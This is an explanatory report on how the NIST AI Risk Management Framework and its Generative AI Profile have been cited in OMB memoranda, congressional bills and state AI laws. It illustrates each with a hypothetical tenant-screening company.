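# Adoption of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in Law, Policy and Industry

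## What the framework asks for and what "voluntary" means

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a free guide for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence and want to manage its risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license AI products or fine companies, and the AI RMF by itself does not require anyone to do anything. White House memoranda, state statutes, company policies and foreign guidance have still cited it, though some of those citations have since disappeared. The effect a citation can have depends largely on what NIST included in the document and what it left out.

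In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary resource for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST wrote the framework for every sector and use, so the same text has to serve a hospital, a bank and a landlord.

According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, drafting took 18 months and more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December and two public drafts in 2022, each with its own workshop.

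### The four functions

The operational part of the AI RMF is a list of outcomes called the Core. NIST sorts them into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), then into categories and subcategories. Each subcategory describes in a sentence or two what should be true of an organization. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13.

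As a hypothetical example of how the list applies, a company manages apartment buildings and uses AI to screen rental applicants. The company bought the software, so it is the deployer (the party that puts a system to use), and the vendor is the developer (the party that builds or supplies it). The software reads each applicant's credit history, income and court records and returns a score, which leasing staff usually follow.

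The Govern function covers the company itself. The company makes an inventory of its AI systems, works out which laws apply to them, trains the leasing staff, and has its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. It also plans for what to do if the vendor's product fails and for how to retire the software. Afterwards, it has on file the inventory, a written policy that assigns roles, and a contingency plan.

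Under Map, the company has to write down what the score is for, who could get hurt, the limits of what the software can determine, how staff are supposed to oversee it, and where the vendor's data come from. Then it lists the possible impacts with the likelihood and size of each, since NIST defines risk as a combination of the two. One entry might be an eviction record that belongs to somebody else with the same name. That may be unlikely for any given applicant, but it can keep a person from getting a home. The record should be good enough to support a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.

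In Measure, the longest function, the company tests whether the score predicts missed rent in its own buildings as well as in the vendor's sample, how often the software matches a record to the wrong person, and whether approval rates differ by race or disability. NIST also wants regular assessments to involve people other than the system's front-line developers, and it wants those affected to have a way to report problems and appeal. The company then has a test report that describes its methods and lists the risks it could not measure.

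Much of this testing follows NIST's account of a trustworthy AI system, which has seven headings:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. These characteristics can conflict. For example, a company needs data on applicants' race to compare approval rates across racial groups, but it might prefer not to hold that data for privacy reasons. The AI RMF contains no rule for settling such conflicts, and NIST lists guidance on trade-offs as future work in the accompanying roadmap.

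Under the Manage function, the company decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and it should consider whether a method without AI would do the job. It gives somebody the authority to switch the software off and documents whatever risk remains. Once the system is running, the company handles appeals and tells the affected people about errors. Its records include the decision and the reasons for it, a monitoring plan and an incident log.

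NIST expects most users to set up Govern first and then start on Map. After that the order is up to them, and the work repeats for as long as the system runs.

### The Playbook and the profiles

Outcomes in the Core, such as "Fairness and bias are evaluated," give little practical guidance. NIST therefore publishes a companion, the Playbook, which suggests concrete actions for reaching them. Like the AI RMF, the Playbook is optional, and users can choose the suggestions that suit them.

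A profile adapts the Core to a particular setting, based on the user's legal requirements, resources and risk tolerance. NIST slides by Stanley give "hiring or fair housing" as examples, so the rental company could write its own profile, or landlords could write one jointly. A profile can also compare an organization's current state with its target state, or cover a technology that many sectors share.

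The best-known profile is of that last sort. NIST released the Generative AI Profile in July 2024, in response to the 2023 executive order on AI. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content. Confusingly, its formal title opens with the same words as its parent's: NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known by its number, NIST AI 600-1. It defines twelve risks:

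- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a system states with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too heavily on a system or becoming emotionally entangled with it
- information integrity, which includes disinformation campaigns
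- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning suppliers' parts that nobody can properly trace

If the rental company had a chatbot summarize each applicant's file, confabulation would be an obvious worry, because the summary could include an eviction that never happened. The profile pairs the risks with suggested actions. *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a web page by one of the groups that gave NIST input, puts the number of actions at more than 200.

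The profile is dated. NIST limited it to risks that had an evidence base when it was written and left out speculative risks that more advanced systems might bring. Its statement that language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a web search offers is based on studies of models from 2024 or earlier.

### What "voluntary" means

The AI RMF is voluntary in that it creates no legal duty by itself. When an organization has to follow it, the duty comes from another source, such as a statute, an instruction to an agency or a contract with a customer.

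The framework is also voluntary in that it sets no pass marks, which causes more trouble for anyone who wants to rely on it. The company should evaluate bias and document the results, but no subcategory specifies how large a gap between groups is too large. The closest thing to a threshold is Measure 2.6, under which a system's remaining risk must not exceed the risk the organization is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims (its risk tolerance). The organization sets this tolerance, but NIST tells it to follow existing law and sector rules first and, where there are none, to define a "reasonable" tolerance. Guidance on how to do that is another item on the roadmap's list of future work.

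Two organizations may respond differently to the same risk and both be consistent with the AI RMF. Suppose two landlords use the same software, and both find that it attaches a stranger's eviction record to 1 applicant in 200. One stops using the software, while the other accepts the error rate, writes down why and opens an appeals line.

Users can also choose how much of the Core to apply. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and that some organizations may select from among the categories and subcategories. A company that has worked through nine of the 72 subcategories can truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF. NIST does not certify users of the framework. In its 2021 concept paper, NIST asked for comments on a structure of Core, Profiles and Tiers. The tiers might have allowed some grading, since those in NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework describe how rigorous an organization's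 practices are. Version 1.0 of the AI RMF has the Core and the profiles but no tiers.

The AI RMF is usually compared with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and review routines an organization uses to run its AI. The standard dates from December 2023, eleven months after the AI RMF, according to a timeline in Schlenoff's keynote for an American National Standards Institute summit. Adopting it is also voluntary, but it consists of requirements, and an outside auditor can check whether an organization meets them and grant or refuse a certificate. The certificate covers the management system, so it would not prove that the rental company's scores are fair.

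A binding rule works differently from both. The Fair Housing Act bars landlords from discriminating by race or disability, among other grounds. The company cannot choose which parts of the Act to follow based on its resources, and an applicant who suffers discrimination can sue.

People like to cite the AI RMF because it is free, comes from a federal agency with a reputation for neutrality, fits any sector, and sets no numerical thresholds. For the same reasons, the claim "we comply with the AI RMF" is not very informative. An outsider can check narrower claims, such as which subcategories the company applied, which records it kept, and what risk tolerance it chose. There is no test for compliance as a whole, and a legislature or agency that wants one has to decide for itself which outcomes count, how much is enough, and who judges. It would also be relying on a method whose benefits are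 unproven. When NIST published the AI RMF, it had yet to work out how to measure whether using the framework does any good, and it put that task on the roadmap as well.

### Where the text stands

NIST planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, however, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In March 2026 slides, NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its Action Plan tasks. In August 2026, NIST's pages still carried version 1.0, with a note that a revised version was in progress. Some websites describe a "version 2.0", but NIST's pages offered no such text.

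In the Core, the instruction mostly affects Govern 3, the category that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Outside that category, Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who work out a system's context. The Core's tables don't mention misinformation or climate change. Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact, and NIST could probably read the instruction as either applying to it or not. The Generative AI Profile looks more exposed because it has entries on environmental impacts and information integrity, although the instruction names only the AI RMF. The instruction covers diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change, but not testing for bias, which matters most to a rejected applicant.

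NIST continues to build on the framework. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to NIST's main *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile is meant to point infrastructure operators toward specific risk-management practices.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump issued the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order applies to new non-statutory material such as websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier publications stay as they are.

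The order also applies the existing statutory definition of AI, unchanged, to the new term. That definition, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. The rental company's scoring software is therefore "super intelligence" in federal usage. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry typically uses the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The definition may still change. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new one for Congress to consider.

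NIST has only partly made the switch. A day after the order, its web page for the "SI Program" still listed the "NIST AI RMF Team" as the contact. The AI RMF keeps its name for now because it was published before the order. A revised edition would be a new document, so the order would presumably apply to it. Giella reports that California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Some state laws refer to whatever version of the AI RMF is current, and the next version may have a different title.

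## How federal agencies were told to use it

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, oversees the internal management of the federal government for the president. It can turn guidance into an instruction by sending a memorandum to agency heads. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes OMB's 2024 and 2025 memoranda on AI as binding, because an agency that cannot meet the requirements for an AI system must stop using it. OMB has no such power over private firms. Both memoranda govern only agencies' own use of AI, and OMB added that they give the public no rights or obligations.

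In October 2023 the president told OMB to draw on the AI RMF when it wrote rules for agencies. The memorandum OMB issued five months later names the framework in one passage, which suggests that agencies use it.

### From the executive order to the memorandum

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, listed the AI RMF among the steps that the administration would build on. The order also gave NIST 270 days to produce companion resources for the framework, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). NIST produced the Generative AI Profile in response.

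A separate passage of the order, which Friedler and Selbst quote, required OMB to set minimum risk-management practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", practices derived from the AI RMF and from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House white paper on protecting the public from harmful automated systems. The order named six such practices, including public consultation, checks on data quality and human review of adverse decisions.

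OMB published a draft two days later and issued the final version, known as M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. Its full title is *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The AI RMF appears in section 5(c), on page 16. OMB told agencies that they must look for risks beyond those its own practices address. To fill such gaps, it wrote, agencies "are encouraged to promote and to incorporate, as appropriate, additional best practices". It listed the AI RMF as one example, along with the Blueprint, international standards and a set of workplace principles. Because OMB only encouraged these additional practices, an agency could comply fully with M-24-10 without using the AI RMF.

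OMB also referred to the framework indirectly, by encouraging agencies that buy generative AI to include relevant NIST standards produced under the executive order in their contracts. Those standards presumably included the Generative AI Profile, which NIST had not yet finished.

### What M-24-10 required

The binding part of M-24-10 applied to two categories of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI produces an output that serves as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. "Safety-impacting" AI can significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed uses it presumed to fall into each category, and it included tenant screening among the rights-impacting ones. These requirements did not bind the private rental company from the earlier example, because they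 covered only a federal agency's own screening. OMB encouraged agencies to consider attaching the practices to federal grants but did not require it.

Nine minimum practices applied to both categories, and six more applied to rights-impacting AI alone. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to follow them or stop using the AI. There were two ways to get more room:

- **Extensions.** OMB could give an agency up to one more year for a particular use.
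- **Waivers.** An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. That officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers, had to report each one to OMB within 30 days, and had to reassess it if circumstances changed significantly. The memorandum did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the practices.

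The practices fit the four functions of the AI RMF fairly well. Suppose a federal agency used the rental company's software to assign housing to its staff. Three of the practices would work like this:

- **Impact assessment (Map).** The agency writes down what the score is for, what benefit it expects, who stands to be harmed, and where the data come from.
- **Real-world testing (Measure).** It tests the software under conditions close to those of actual use. It also checks whether accuracy differs between demographic groups, which OMB required for rights-impacting AI.
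- **Ongoing monitoring (Manage).** It watches for declining performance, has people review the system at least once a year, and deals with new risks.

The chief AI officer and the agency's inventory of AI systems correspond to the AI RMF's Govern function. But OMB was stricter than NIST about what happens after a bad result. The AI RMF let the agency accept a risk that fell within its own tolerance, while M-24-10 required it to stop using the software for decisions if it could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination. Like NIST, OMB set no numerical limit, so the agency still had to judge what "adequately" meant.

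OMB's memo M-24-10 could fit the NIST framework well without borrowing from it. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB borrowed mostly from the Blueprint. They compare the texts and find shared sentences on real-world testing, similar wording on appeals, and nearly the same three groups of protected interests. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so this is an insider's account by someone with a stake in the Blueprint's reputation, but readers can check the matching sentences themselves.

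Their explanation is that the AI RMF leaves risk tolerance to the user, but OMB wanted to tell agencies which harms they had to address, and the Blueprint already had a list.

### How purchasing carries the practices to vendors

Agencies often need a vendor's help to meet the minimum practices. Under M-24-10, an agency that could not get a system's data had to obtain a sufficient description of that data from the vendor. If it could not access the code or model, it had to test the product from outside, for instance by sending test data to the vendor and getting the results back.

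OMB covered purchasing in separate memoranda. In M-24-18, from September 2024, it told agencies to make sure that the AI they bought complied with M-24-10 whenever it affected rights or safety. OMB replaced M-24-18 in April 2025 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The new memorandum is largely about cost, competition and avoiding dependence on one supplier, according to AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*. Friedler and Selbst quote a line from it saying that contracts "must ensure compliance" with the minimum practices for sensitive uses.

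A vendor's duty comes from its contract, so a company that sells nothing to the government has no such duty. The contract must also secure OMB's minimum practices, which differ from the AI RMF. A vendor that already organizes its records by the framework's four functions could probably answer an agency's questions faster, but saying that it follows the AI RMF would not satisfy the requirement.

OMB's governmentwide rules on risk management do not require agencies to treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. Dhiman (2026) writes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly do so, which may be true of particular agencies or contracting officers. Vendors may struggle to work out what the OMB rules do require. FAS, a science policy group, found that AI guidance added to ordinary purchasing rules can be hard to follow, especially about when in a purchase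 to assess risk.

### The reversal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, so M-24-10 stayed in force (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*). Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an immediate review of all actions taken under the old order and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 (Federal Register, 2025).

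OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), on April 3, 2025, only four months after the compliance deadline in M-24-10. In a White House announcement (2025), an official in OMB's technology office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
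|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One category, "high-impact" |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | 365 days, or April 3, 2026 |
| Exceptions | Waivers; extensions of up to one year | Waivers; exemption for small, short pilots |
| Notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Required | No general requirement |
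| Choice of a human alternative | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, where possible |
| Consequence of noncompliance | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |
| AI RMF | Named as an optional source | Not named |

Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much of the earlier policy M-25-21 kept. Agencies still have to test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight and offer appeals. M-25-21 also adds a requirement that the person who accepts the risk sign the impact assessment. But it drops the words "equity" and "bias", and it removes tenant screening from the list of presumed high-impact uses. The general definition still covers decisions that affect access to housing, so an agency would have to work out for itself that its screening software qualifies.

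M-25-21 does not mention NIST. M-24-10 recommended the AI RMF in one sentence and encouraged agencies to develop their own practices in the next. In M-25-21, OMB kept the second sentence, with a shorter list of executive orders, and deleted the first. It also encouraged agencies to look for additional risks instead of requiring them to.

It is hard to tell whether OMB meant anything by the deletion. The new memorandum is about a third shorter, and Friedler and Selbst caution that some cuts may have been made only to shorten it. The deleted text was an optional example, so it would have been easy to cut. The legal basis had also changed. The order that told OMB to use the AI RMF had been revoked, and one of the two statutes that still required a memorandum pointed OMB to principles in a 2020 Trump order. Hostility to the framework seems a less likely reason, since three months later the White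 House told NIST to revise it rather than withdraw it.

### What agency records show

M-24-10 gave each agency 180 days to publish a compliance plan or state that it did not use AI. The Small Business Administration's page for its plan, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, is dated October 2024. Most agencies also had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2024 inventories listed more than 2,000 uses in total, according to Friedler and Selbst. The entries range from software that detects invasive bullfrogs to a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that assesses patients' risk of suicide.

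That number is little evidence of how widely agencies used the AI RMF. It counts uses of AI, many of them harmless, and agencies had to list those uses whether or not they had consulted the framework. For sensitive systems, OMB asked agencies to report the risks, the steps taken to manage them and any waivers. It did not ask them in M-24-10 to report whether they used the AI RMF.

Auditors did not need the AI RMF to assess agencies' use of AI either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had published its own AI accountability framework in June 2021, a year and a half before NIST released version 1.0.

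The records are also limited evidence that AI systems became safer. Friedler and Selbst note that OMB has a single technical office to oversee thousands of AI uses across fields in which it has little expertise. It therefore needs requirements that are easy to check, which mostly concern whether an agency followed a procedure. An agency can show OMB a signed impact assessment for tenant-screening software that still attaches eviction records to the wrong people.

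### Bills to make it mandatory

Some members of Congress have tried to require agencies by statute to use the framework, which OMB did not do in M-24-10. Senators Moran and Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023, and a bipartisan group led by Representative Lieu introduced a House version in January 2024. MeriTalk reported that agencies had no duty to use the framework at that point. According to Warner's office, the bill would have made OMB issue guidance requiring agencies to incorporate the framework into their risk management. Congress did not pass it, and AGORA lists the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* as defunct.

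Lieu, Nunn and Beyer tried again on May 14, 2026, with H.R. 8819, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the House science committee. Will (2026), in *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*, reported that it would mandate use of the AI RMF. The bill's long title says the same. The operative text in a draft of the 2026 act from March is more roundabout:

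1. NIST writes standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements, for AI that agencies or their contractors use. These have to be consistent with the AI RMF "to the extent practicable".
2. NIST's director decides when a standard is ready for widespread use by agencies.
3. The director sends it to the Secretary of Commerce to issue under 40 U.S.C. 11331, the law that lets the secretary make NIST's computing standards binding on agencies.

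Agencies would have to follow new standards based on the AI RMF, while the framework itself would remain guidance. The draft bill sets no deadline for NIST to finish the standards, so it could become law and change little for years. It exempts national security systems.

In support of the 2023 bill, Warner's office argued that agencies should follow practices that experts have already developed, and that checking AI systems would reduce risk and increase trust in government. The R Street Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, also thought the bill could make federal AI safer and more secure. Another advantage of a statute, made obvious by the events of 2025, is that a new president cannot revoke it.

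The main problem with a mandate, based on Friedler and Selbst's point about risk tolerance, is that an order to "use the AI RMF" might change agencies' paperwork and little else. The 2026 draft partly addresses this problem by calling for minimum requirements and for standards that allow conformity assessment, a check of whether a system or organization meets them. NIST would then have to make the decisions it avoided in 2023, such as how large an error rate is acceptable. The White House's complaint about bureaucracy would also apply, particularly if agencies had to follow the new standards on top of M-25-21.

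Both the 2024 U.S. House bill and the 2026 draft define the framework as NIST's 2023 document "or any successor document", so the definition would always refer to the current version. Congress would not have to amend the law each time NIST updates the text, but a White House instruction to NIST, like the one in July 2025, could change the basis for agencies' legal duties without a vote in Congress.

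## How state laws turned it into a yardstick and a defense

OMB could instruct only federal agencies. State legislatures can regulate private companies, and a few of them have written NIST's documents into AI bills. None of these bills simply orders companies to follow NIST. States have used the documents in three narrower ways:

- **Yardstick.** A statute requires a risk-management program, and the AI RMF helps a court decide whether the program is reasonable.
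- **Condition of a defense.** A company that broke the law can escape liability if it meets certain conditions, one of which involves a NIST document.
- **Suggestion.** A regulator names the AI RMF as something companies may use.

The statutes give a company that follows NIST less protection from liability than people often claim when they merge these uses of the framework. How much less depends on the exact wording of each statute, including conjunctions such as "and".

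### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, made the most elaborate use of the framework. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as housing, jobs, loans and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". That term included unlawful differential impact as well as unlawful treatment, so a company could be responsible for a skewed result it never intended.

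Section 6-1-1703(2) required deployers to run a risk-management program, with an exemption for some that had fewer than 50 employees. The program had to be "reasonable considering" four things:

1. the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act (or else a framework that the attorney general designated)
2. the deployer's size and complexity
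3. the nature, scope and intended uses of its AI systems
4. the sensitivity and volume of the data

Because the first item contains "or", a deployer could work from the AI RMF alone. It did not have to complete all 72 subcategories, and a regional landlord could do less than a national bank. But even if a deployer had completed all 72, the attorney general could still have argued that its program was too limited for such sensitive data. The legislature left the attorney general and the courts to decide, case by case, how much was enough.

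The act also gave deployers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court had to conclude they had used reasonable care unless the other side disproved it. To get the presumption, a deployer had to comply with all of section 6-1-1703 and with the attorney general's rules. That meant running the program, assessing each system's impact every year, notifying consumers and offering appeals. The AI RMF mattered here only because it was part of the test for the program. Read literally, the condition is partly circular, because section 6-1-1703 contains the duty of care that the presumption was supposed to show a deployer had met. Developers had a similar presumption, but their section does not mention the AI RMF.

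Section 6-1-1706(3) added an affirmative defense, meaning facts that a defendant can prove to escape liability even if the violation occurred. The company had to show both of the following:

- It discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, through an internal review, or through adversarial testing or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).
- It was "otherwise in compliance with" the latest AI RMF **and** ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

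The legislature joined NIST and ISO with "or" in the program requirement but with "and" in the defense. A deployer with a reasonable program based on the AI RMF alone could therefore fail to qualify for the defense. The difference may have been a drafting accident, but the deployer bore the burden of proof and could not safely assume that a court would ignore it. The deployer would also have had trouble proving "compliance" with the AI RMF, which has no test for compliance.

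Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued under the act. They would not have helped a landlord against a rejected applicant who sued under the Fair Housing Act.

### Repeal before it took effect

The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In August 2025, Polis signed a bill that postponed it to June 30, 2026, according to a guide from the vendor GLACIS (2026).

On April 9, 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports. xAI argued, among other things, that the act burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and violated the Equal Protection Clause, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The US Department of Justice moved to join the suit on April 24. In its announcement, the department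 objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The exemption covered using AI to expand an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This objection is to the duty that the AI RMF was supposed to help measure, so it would apply equally to an act that never cited NIST.

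On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI act (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly). The 2024 act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and no court will have to decide whether a program was "reasonable considering" the AI RMF.

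The new act names neither NIST nor ISO. Davis Polk points out that it also drops the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, so there is no longer a program to measure against the AI RMF. Instead, a deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in important decisions and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. It must also tell them how to correct wrong data, offer human review where that is commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to cure a curable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated.

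PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes. GLACIS attributes it to doubts among companies and legislators about whether the old model was feasible. The new duties are easier to check, since whether an applicant received an explanation within 30 days is less open to dispute than whether a program was reasonable.

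The main argument against the change is that Colorado dropped companies' duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains. Companies still have to obey anti-discrimination law, but the new act does not make them test for violations. The act's effect also depends heavily on the attorney general's rules, which consumer groups including EPIC want him to strengthen. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the October draft go beyond the statute.

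The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's suit could delay it. The suit was still going in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

### Texas and the Generative AI Profile

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) has been in force since January 2026. It does not require a risk-management program, but it forbids developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the act, disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent.

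Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, and he must first notify the company in writing and wait 60 days. He cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

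NIST comes in at section 552.105(e). A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through any of these:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework

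Complying with the NIST framework is neither sufficient nor necessary for the defense. The company must also discover the violation itself. If the attorney general finds it first, even perfect NIST records do not satisfy the provision, and the company has to rely on the 60-day cure period. A company that finds the problem through testing or a customer's complaint does not need to follow any framework.

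The choice of document is also odd, because many of the decisions that raise discrimination claims come from software that only produces a score and is not generative AI. A company with such software would presumably rely on the AI RMF itself as "another" recognized framework. HB 149 also contains a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, but the presumption has no connection to NIST, and its effect is unclear because the chapter never otherwise imposes a duty of reasonable care.

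No court appears to have ruled on what "substantially complies" means, and no public enforcement action seems to have tested the phrase. The statute does not specify whether a company must take most of the profile's suggested actions, take only the relevant ones, or just make a serious effort. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly deceiving and harming Texans, but *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) does not mention HB 149. Enforcement could increase under Paxton's elected successor, who has pledged more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

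### One company under three laws

Suppose a tenant-screening firm with 400 employees builds its own scoring software and uses it to accept or reject applicants on behalf of landlords. The firm follows the AI RMF but not ISO/IEC 42001. An internal review finds that the software rejects Black applicants far more often than white applicants with similar rental histories.

Had **Colorado's 2024 act** taken effect, the firm would be too large for the small-deployer exemption. If the skew amounted to unlawful discrimination, the firm would have 90 days from the discovery to notify the attorney general. If the attorney general sued, the firm's AI RMF records would help to show that its program was reasonable. If the firm had also done the impact assessments and met the section's other requirements, the court would presume that it used reasonable care. The affirmative defense would be harder to establish.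 The firm found the problem through an internal review and can cure it, but it lacks ISO/IEC 42001, so it would have to persuade the court that it complied with another acceptable framework.

**Texas's HB 149.** The skew alone does not prove a violation, so the firm may not need a defense. If the review also turns up emails showing that a manager chose a data source because it would screen out Black applicants, there is evidence of intent. The firm can then argue that it discovered the violation through internal review while substantially complying with the AI RMF. If a statistical test exposed the scheme, the firm could instead argue that it discovered the violation through testing, without relying on the AI RMF. Any serious review of scoring software involves some testing, so the framework may rarely decide a case.

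**Colorado's 2026 act** does not require the firm to conduct the review or report the result, but the firm must give each rejected applicant an explanation and a way to correct the data. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require the firm to disclose the applicant's score if the score was a principal reason for the rejection. The draft presumes that human review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, and its examples treat the loss of housing as such a harm.

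These rights would be very useful to an applicant whose file contains a stranger's eviction record. They would help less with the skew in rejections, because applicants who see only their own files cannot tell that the software rejects one group more often. Applicants could still sue under state or federal anti-discrimination law, and the new act provides that complying with it is no defense to such a claim. The firm could offer its AI RMF records as evidence of care, but the applicants could use the same records to show that it knew about the problem.

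### Montana, Virginia and the insurance regulators

Montana's Senate Bill 212 of 2025 adopted a yardstick similar to Colorado's, but only for deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure, a much smaller group. They must develop a reasonable risk-management policy that considers the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework. The requirement would cover a power company that uses AI this way, but not the tenant-screening firm.

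Virginia's House Bill 2094 came closest to the popular idea that following NIST's framework gives legal protection. It would have presumed that a high-risk system met the bill's related requirements if it conformed to the latest AI RMF, to ISO/IEC 42001, or to a comparable framework. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025.

The model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in December 2023 suggests the AI RMF but does not require it. The bulletin asks insurers to have a written program for their AI systems and names the AI RMF as a framework they may rely on in whole or in part. Insurers that use it must still obey insurance laws. The bulletin applies to a state's insurers only after the state issues it. It cites version 1.0, whereas Colorado, Texas, Montana and Virginia all referred to the current version.

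### When NIST changes the text

Federal edits to the framework can affect state laws that cite "the latest version", just as they can affect the congressional bills. If Colorado's 2024 act had survived, the White House's order to remove diversity, equity and inclusion language from the framework would have changed how a state anti-discrimination law measured reasonableness.

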